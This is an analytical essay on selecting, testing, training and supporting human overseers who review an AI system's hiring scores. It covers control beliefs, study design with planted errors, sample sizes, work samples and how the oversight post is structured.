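Researchers who want AI developers to learn from hazardous industries are often thinking of lessons about systems. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven such lessons from a field that has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. A principle for designing and governing a plant can apply to AI even if a correlation from a questionnaire given to workers does not.

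On balance, the objections rule out assuming that any correlation found in hazardous work will be the same size in AI oversight. They are weaker against the mechanism. An overseer who believes that care prevents harm should still have some reason to take care if they have time, useful information and real authority. But that care can lead them either to accept an output or to reject it.

### When an internal belief leads people to reject advice

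Nurses who want to prevent harm usually do so by following the rules. In the card game, players with a more internal locus of control tended to follow fewer suggestions, but the trend was not statistically significant. If both results are real, the belief that makes nurses follow safety rules could make overseers reject an AI's suggestions, which helps only if the AI is wrong often enough.

Whether additional rejections do more good than harm depends on how well the overseer picks out wrong outputs. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Additional rejections made at random do more good than harm only when (1 − *a*) × *k* is greater than *a*. For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, *k* has to be more than 9. For the same AI, if both mistakes are equally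 harmful, a wrong output has to be more than nine times as likely as a right one to draw an additional rejection, and a general preference for one's own opinion will rarely be that accurate.

Rejecting too much advice is also a problem in some jobs. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they thought was another person. Participants made too little use of both advisers. In a job like this, selecting people who trust their own judgement even more could worsen results.

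Sharan and Romano suggest that players with an internal locus of control rejected advice to protect their self-esteem, because they would blame themselves for trusting a bad suggestion and preferred to make their own mistakes. One such player, aged 19, described a more reasonable approach. He worked out his answer before looking at the suggestion, thought again if the two differed, and mostly kept his own. An employer might want a hiring manager to work this way. The approach could not help in the game, where the suggestions were random, but a hiring manager could listen to the recording.

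This suggests how the two findings could be consistent. A nurse with an internal control belief follows the procedure because it is the best known way to prevent harm. In a review post, the equivalent procedure is to check the evidence and then keep or change the score accordingly. An internal belief should then lead to more checking, but its effect on overrides would depend on how many errors the manager finds, so an employer who counted only overrides could miss the benefit.

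Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that helps to separate these effects. It requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Control beliefs are clearly connected with acting, but they help someone tell right advice from wrong only if they lead that person to gather more evidence. A more internal belief about control could help a manager who recognises a wrong score but assumes that nothing will change, though it might lead only to confident mistakes if the manager cannot recognise a wrong score.

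How much control a system gives people may also affect whether they reject its advice. Morrison, Kelson and colleagues, in *You're not the boss of me, algorithm*, asked 159 people to forecast students' results on a mathematics test with help from an algorithm. Participants who had more control at the point of decision followed the algorithm more closely. If people with an internal locus of control reject advice because they dislike losing control, they might reject it less often when the interface leaves the decision to them. But the experiment does not test this explanation, because it varied how much control people had, not how much control they believe they have over life or safety.

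### Verdicts for warnings, deference and responsibility

The most direct evidence would come from measuring safety locus of control in working overseers and then recording what they did. No such evidence exists for any of the three outcomes, so the grade for each verdict in the table reflects how closely the available studies match this design.

| Outcome | Closest evidence | How direct it is | Verdict |
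|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to failures and warnings | Conscientiousness correlates at 0.19 with monitoring and 0.26 with performance using automation | Moderately direct for conscientiousness, since it includes recorded performance with automation; indirect for control beliefs | Conscientiousness probably gives a small advantage under light workload; control beliefs remain unproven |
| Deference to outputs | An internal locus of control correlated at -0.17 with following random suggestions | Fairly close to the task, but from one inconclusive experiment with a general scale | The hazardous-work finding does not carry over, and even the direction is uncertain |
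| Responsibility for safety | Control beliefs correlate at 0.28 with safe behaviour across studies, and at 0.23 among nurses | Indirect, because it comes from other jobs and mostly from self-reports | A small benefit for checking and reporting is plausible where overseers have real authority |

The conclusion about attention is the best supported, but it concerns conscientiousness, and its evidence comes more from experiments with automation than from studies of hazardous work. Abilities also predict performance better than conscientiousness does. In the meta-analysis by Brady and colleagues, performance with automation correlated at 0.52 with spatial ability and at 0.43 with working memory. Little beyond a plausible argument about motivation suggests that control beliefs affect attention to warnings.

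The card game seems more relevant to deference than the study of steelworkers because its advice was labelled as coming from AI. However, the suggestions were random, so the game could not test whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It still justifies caution, because it shows that a stronger belief in one's own control over outcomes might lead people to reject more correct outputs.

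Responsibility for safety has more evidence from hazardous work than attention to warnings or deference to outputs, but all of it is indirect. The case for applying this evidence to AI oversight is strongest for reporting problems, because reporting differs least between jobs. It is weakest where managers ignore reports, because overseers there would be right to believe that safety is outside their control. Researchers cannot estimate how much a belief in personal control helps until they have recorded what overseers report.

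### The study that is missing

A suitable study would recruit working overseers, such as hiring managers from several companies who already review AI scores. Before the study began, the researchers would measure the overseers' general and safety locus of control, conscientiousness, propensity to trust and working memory. They would need a version of the safety scale with items about harm to applicants, and have to test it on a separate sample first.

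Measuring the beliefs beforehand is important because using AI might change them. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) describes a writing experiment in which, to allow for this, participants complete the same four-item scale before and after they write. Overseers could also answer the questionnaire again at the end. If someone had become more fatalistic after eight weeks with a poor system, the researchers would then not mistake that change for the person's original trait.

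Each overseer would review 25 closed applications in an hour a day for eight weeks, or 1,000 in all. A panel of recruiters would already have agreed on the right decision for each. The AI would be right in 95 percent of cases for four weeks and in 75 percent for the other four, in random order, giving 25 and 125 planted errors respectively. The AI's reliability is likely to affect how much overseers rely on it, because in *Automated decision aids* an aid that was right 75 percent of the time influenced people's choices less than more reliable ones did. Because the applications would be closed, no planted error could make anyone lose out on a job. The researchers would tell overseers in advance that there were planted errors, but not where, and would keep individual results from their employers.

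Only some of the planted errors would come with an alert, and some correct scores would carry a false alert. The errors would have to appear at irregular intervals, because people in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to check more carefully just after a visible failure. Otherwise, an overseer who met several errors in a row could look more attentive than a colleague whose errors were far apart.

For a random tenth of the applications, overseers would record their own judgement before seeing the AI's score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that such judgements let researchers compare the final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. Asking for a judgement every time would change the job, since overseers normally see the score first.

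The software would log which recordings each overseer opened, how long they spent on each application, what they overrode and what they reported. This log suits the definitions in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, where reliance means leaving the system's work alone when there is no alert, and intervention means taking over. The researchers would also count responses to correct outputs and false alerts, to separate skill from a general readiness to intervene. Time is worth logging because, in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found defects tended to spend longer on the task. Physiological measurements varied too much between participants in that study to serve as a general indicator of oversight.

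A correlation of 0.15 is a reasonable target when choosing the sample size. Suppose the true correlation between the belief and catching errors is 0.2, and overseers' long-run detection rates have a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 25 errors per overseer, the measured detection rates would have a reliability of about 0.72. If the questionnaire is as reliable as the nurses' scale (0.77), the researchers would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.15.

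To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual significance level of 0.05, a study needs roughly this many people:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*))² + 3

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Arctanh converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant. For *r* = 0.15 it gives 0.151, so the study needs about 347 people. With only 12 planted errors per person, the expected correlation would fall to 0.13 and the study would need about 460 people.

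In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about aircraft, some of them with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. That is enough to measure very precisely how each person decides, but 24 people are too few to show how a trait relates to performance, no matter how many decisions each person makes.

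The most important question is whether internal control beliefs help people oversee an unreliable AI but have no effect, or even do harm, when the AI is reliable. This would be a statistical interaction, and the number of participants needed to detect it depends on its form and on the study design.

| What the researchers want to detect | Design | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.15 overall | Any | 347 |
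| 0.15 with one AI, zero with the other | Each overseer works with one AI | About 1,380 |
| 0.15 with one AI, zero with the other | Each works with both, and their behaviour with the two correlates at 0.5 | About 350 |
| The same | As above, but the behaviour correlates at only 0.3 | About 490 |
| 0.15 with one AI, -0.15 with the other | Each overseer works with one AI | About 350 |

The study needs far fewer participants if each overseer works with both systems, but someone who starts with the unreliable AI may stay suspicious of the reliable one. The researchers would therefore have to compare the two orders. If the order mattered much, they could use only the data from the first four weeks, but they would then need the larger sample.

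The researchers would also have to allow for dropouts. The nurses' study lost 16 percent of its participants between two surveys four weeks apart, and at that rate they would have to recruit about 410 overseers to finish with 347. Those 347 would spend nearly 14,000 hours on the test cases, or about eight years of full-time work, so several large employers would probably have to share the cost. A null result would still be useful, because an observed correlation of zero would have a margin of error from about -0.11 to 0.11, which would rule out all but a very small overall effect of safety locus of control.

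## Selecting, training and supporting overseers

Until researchers test control beliefs in working overseers, employers have to select overseers using weaker evidence. A personality questionnaire costs little, but it is worth using only if the people it selects perform noticeably better.

### Hiring by trait

Suppose a trait correlates at 0.15 with how well people catch an AI's errors, and a company hires only from the half of its candidates who score higher on that trait. If scores follow a bell curve, that half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, so hiring from it raises average performance by 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12 standard deviations. About 55 percent of the people the company hires would be above-median performers, compared with 50 percent if it hired at random. If overseers catch 60 percent of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points,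 the new staff would catch about 62 percent.

If 100 people apply, the company rejects 50, about 23 of whom would have performed above the median. A stricter cut-off would raise the detection rate further, but taking only the top tenth would still raise it to just 64 percent, and the company would need ten candidates for every post.

Other ways of choosing staff seem to work better. Criteria Corp, which sells hiring tests, lists estimates from a 2021 meta-analysis of how well various methods predict job performance. The figure for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, is 0.33, down from 0.54 in a 1998 analysis. The table shows what each method would achieve if a company hired the top half of its candidates.

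| Method | Correlation with performance | Gain in standard deviations | Above-median performers among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait questionnaire (assumed) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.26 | 61% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.34 | 64% |

The comparison somewhat favours the last three methods, because their figures include statistical corrections that the assumed 0.15 does not. Those figures also describe jobs in general, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* recommends that employers consider how much such estimates vary between studies, as well as their average. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023) adds that interviews and work samples can measure almost any skill. A structured interview about teamwork, however, would reveal little about whether someone can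 spot a wrong score.

Direct evidence also supports testing for over-reliance itself. In the experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout but had only marginal correlations with the Big Five and need for cognition. A personality questionnaire may therefore not identify the people who consistently accept too many wrong outputs.

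### Testing candidates with planted errors

A work sample for the hiring manager's post would consist of closed applications, some with scores that the company knows to be wrong. Airports already test security staff in a similar way. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries require this testing, which is also used to identify screeners who miss too much.

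Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million responses to planted images by 728 screeners at a European airport. They worked out how many images a screener has to see before the score reliably reflects that person's ability. Their results fit a simple formula:

n = *k* × *R* / (1 − *R*)

Here *n* is the number of planted errors and *R* is the reliability the employer wants. The constant *k* is the chance variance in a single case divided by the true variance between people. At the airport *k* was about 53. If candidates for the hiring post have the mean of 60 percent and standard deviation of 15 points assumed above, *k* is only about 10.

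| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Planted errors per person, airport average | Planted errors per candidate, hiring post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 23 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person, at the least | 214 | 39 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about one person, ideally | 481 | 87 |

The airport needed more because its screeners were trained and certified and caught most of the planted items, so their scores differed little. Applicants probably differ more, but no one has measured by how much, so an employer should treat the last column as optimistic. Even on those assumptions, a candidate who catches 15 of 25 errors could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent, and two candidates would have to differ by about seven errors before chance became an unlikely explanation.

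Testing overseers on easy errors wastes time, because nearly everyone catches them. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) compared screeners' detection rates on odd and even days. Among 333 cabin baggage screeners, who caught almost everything, the two rates correlated at only 0.33 over seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month.

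The test also needs to include correct scores, since a candidate who overrides every score would catch every planted error. Cabin screeners in the same study flagged from 0 to 19 percent of bags without a planted item, although a few of those bags may have held real prohibited objects.

Screeners' performance on planted images predicts their performance on real threats. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with actual prohibited items, and screeners found 79 percent of them. Buser and colleagues found that for each standard deviation a screener scored higher on the planted images, the odds of finding a real item were about 46 percent higher, which would take an average screener from 79 to about 85 percent. They warn that screeners who see threats only through the software may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item. A hiring manager could similarly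 learn to recognise the company's test cases and check the rest less carefully.

A short test also doesn't show whether a candidate will keep looking for errors through a month with very few of them. People are less likely to notice a target when it is rare, so a two-hour test in which half of the scores are wrong shows only whether the candidate can recognise an error.

### What training changes

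In *The Transfer Problem*, Krauss (2005) surveyed 128 unionised construction workers about how often they used their safety training. Use of the training was almost uncorrelated with work locus of control (-0.08) but correlated fairly strongly (0.45) with how far workers thought foremen and managers supported it. The workers rated both their own use of the training and the support for it, which may inflate the second correlation. Most also said they used their training nearly all the time, which left little variation for any belief to predict.

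The survey measured control beliefs only once, so it can't show whether training changes them. To find out, researchers would have to measure the beliefs before and after a course and compare the change with that in untrained colleagues. Until employers have such evidence, they should judge a course by whether people check more and catch more errors.

Telling people how a system fails may help more than telling them that they are responsible. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received general information, some learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check the dashboard's recommendations more thoroughly, but the message about responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more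 suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more capable people may have done both.

TechDispatch recommends showing operators a sample of cases that the system got wrong, with instructions on how to respond. It cites research on process control in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, but doesn't give the size of the reduction. For hiring managers, the sample could include a garbled transcript and a good applicant with an unusual career. Managers should also learn that an unfair rejection, which may deprive someone of a job, does more harm than a needless interview, which takes an hour.

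It is uncertain how long such gains last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one uneventful task, so an introductory course alone is unlikely to be enough. Repeated tests can also mislead: detection rates at the European airport rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. Employers who want to know whether training has lasted should therefore retest staff after three or six months, using errors they have not seen before.

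### Support fitted to the person

If people differ in how they use AI, the same explanation or prompt may help some and hinder others. In the experiments that Cau and Spano reanalysed, explanations of the individual case seemed to help people with a low need for cognition resist wrong, uncertain recommendations, but led those with a high need to copy more of them.

Even if this difference is real, tailoring explanations to the trait could do harm. The same explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right. The paper reports an improvement of about 6 percent, and the estimate from its model is 8 or 9 percentage points. If a company withheld explanations from its more reflective managers, they would copy fewer of the AI's uncertain errors, but their decisions would probably be less accurate in the much more common cases where the AI is right.

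Support could instead respond to what a person does. *Adjust for Trust* tests assistance that changes with a user's current trust in the AI. It uses a series of 30 problems and counts both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* also suggests adjusting support as a person works, after its results on predicting over-reliance from personality were inconclusive. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, describes software for training airport screeners that makes the images harder as a screener improves.

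If a hiring manager accepts nearly every planted error, the software could hide the AI's score until the manager has recorded a judgement. If a manager overrides many correct scores, the software could show how those applicants did at interview. Neither measure requires a personality test, and the company can withdraw either one if it does not help.

### Changing the post

Even a skilled and well-trained overseer needs time to look at the evidence. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay welfare benefits. TechDispatch reports that many processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Long sessions may also affect performance. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance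 in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. Employers should therefore test different session lengths instead of copying the airport limit.

Formal authority may not be enough if staff think their employer wants something else. TechDispatch describes research on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involving 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A hiring company that wants managers to correct unfair scores has to tell them so, let them halt a batch of rejections, and not penalise them for mistaken overrides.

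Employers can also change which cases reach the overseer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true. They made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases made almost no difference.

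A hiring company should not copy this arrangement directly. If the system were confidently wrong about people with a certain accent, nobody would review their applications. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects made solely by automated processing, as Kupfer and colleagues point out. The company could instead use the AI's confidence to decide how much time each case gets, and still fully review a random sample of confident rejections.

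Such a sample also gives overseers feedback on wrongful rejections, which they otherwise lack. It should include every group of applicants, because a review of typical cases could miss an error that affects only a few people.

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *q* of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *q*², so two people who each miss 40 percent would together miss only 16 percent. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

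*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.375, both reviewers would miss 25 percent of the errors. This could happen if half of the errors were easy and each reviewer missed 10 percent of them, while the other half involved an unfamiliar accent and each missed 70 percent. To keep their mistakes as independent as possible, the second reviewer should see neither the first one's decision nor the AI's score. A second reviewer who knows the accent would help more than another person with the same background. However, adding a second reviewer can also lead to more correct scores being overridden. If either reviewer can stop a rejection, two people who each override 10 percent of correct scores may together override up to 19 percent.

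A second review is also a poor use of time while many cases get no review at all. Suppose 20 of 300 low-scoring applicants are suitable and each reviewer recognises 80 percent of the unfair scores they check. Two reviewers who each replay a separate set of 40 recordings would find about 4.3 of the 20 suitable applicants, but only about 2.6 if they both replayed the same 40.

### Objections to personality screening

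A small correlation makes it hard to justify excluding anyone. Suppose one group of applicants scores 0.3 standard deviations lower on a conscientiousness scale, perhaps because the translated items mean something slightly different to them. If half of the other applicants passed the cut-off, only 38 percent of this group would. EU equality law can treat such a cut-off as indirect discrimination, for instance on grounds of ethnic origin or disability, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An employer would struggle to show that a questionnaire is necessary if it raises detection by two percentage points and a work sample would probably do better. Neuroticism scales are especially risky because they include items on worry and low mood, so a cut-off could exclude people with anxiety or depression who would do the job well.

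Work samples can also disadvantage some groups. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* discusses the trade-off between predicting performance and hiring a diverse staff. Employers should compare pass rates between groups whichever selection method they use, and check that a test of listening skills does not penalise people for an accent or disability irrelevant to the work.

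Answers to a personality test are private, and under EU data protection law an employer needs a lawful reason to collect them and may not keep more than it needs. Consent is a weak basis because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. If a supplier uses AI to evaluate the answers, the test may count as a high-risk system under the AI Act and so require human oversight.

Applicants can fake their answers on personality tests. A score on file also makes it easy for managers to blame a person for problems with the job itself. If someone with a low conscientiousness score misses an error, the score may seem to explain it, even if that person had only 90 seconds for each case.

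The best argument for a questionnaire is that it costs little and may add information to a work sample. If the questionnaire correlates with performance at 0.15, the work sample at 0.33, and the two are uncorrelated with each other, their combined correlation with performance is about 0.36. Hiring the upper half of candidates would then raise performance by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 using the work sample alone, and overseers would catch roughly one more error in every 250. For an employer filling a few posts, this gain seems too small to outweigh the objections. A large employer could collect answers for research only, and test whether they predict performance in its own staff before using them in hiring. Anonymous surveys can also show whether a whole department has stopped believing that its reviews make a difference. If it has, the employer has a reason to examine the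 department's work.

### A staffing decision

Suppose the hiring company has 300 such low-scoring applicants every month, and its one overworked manager prevents only about one of the 20 unfair rejections. The company decides to appoint two people to do the job properly.

It changes the post before advertising the vacancy. Ten minutes for each recording comes to 50 hours a month, or a little over an hour a day for each of the two managers. One of them reviews each case before a rejection letter goes out, and their overrides take effect without further approval. If they recognise 80 percent of the unfair scores, they will prevent 16 unfair rejections a month. Choosing the managers by a trait with a correlation of 0.15 would prevent about one more unfair rejection every three months.

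Four candidates then review 50 short excerpts from closed applications, 25 of which have wrong scores. At three minutes per excerpt, the test takes two and a half hours.

| Candidate | Wrong scores corrected, out of 25 | Right scores overridden, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 3 |
| B | 22 | 12 |
| C | 19 | 4 |
| D | 11 | 2 |

B corrected the most errors but overrode almost half of the correct scores. At that rate, B would send about 67 unsuitable applicants a month to interview, compared with about 17 for A. D missed so many errors that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A and C have results too close to rank, and the company appoints both after they do well in a structured interview, where they describe a mistake that an AI might make and a time when they challenged a decision. It should expect them to prevent closer to 15 than 16 unfair rejections a month, because the best test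 results usually reflect some luck as well as skill.

During training, A and C work through past failures of the system. For one case in ten, the software hides the score until they have recorded their own judgement. Each month, the company adds about 15 closed applications with planted errors. It tells the managers that it does this, but doesn't identify the applications. A recruiter from another team also reviews 30 randomly chosen rejections a month, without seeing the scores or the managers' decisions, and tells both managers about any mistakes.

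The company should look for signs that the arrangement is failing. A high rate of agreement with the AI is one such sign, but it is not proof. TechDispatch cites an external audit that found Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 percent of cases. That rate could mean either that the tool was accurate or that officers had stopped judging for themselves.

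| Sign | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Managers spend less time on a case than the recording lasts | Workload and targets |
| They almost never override a score | Whether they catch planted errors |
| They catch planted errors, but the outside recruiter finds real ones | Whether the planted errors are too easy or look artificial |
| Both miss the same kind of applicant | Training, and whether both rely on the transcript |
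| Overrides fall after a superior complains about them | Whether the managers still have real authority |
| One manager misses many more errors than the other | That manager's cases, training and health, before their ability |

Establishing a difference between the two managers takes months. Each sees about seven or eight planted errors a month, so reaching 25 takes more than three months, and even then a gap of fewer than seven misses could easily be chance. If the company replaces the weaker manager and the successor soon misses just as many errors, it should re-examine the job itself.
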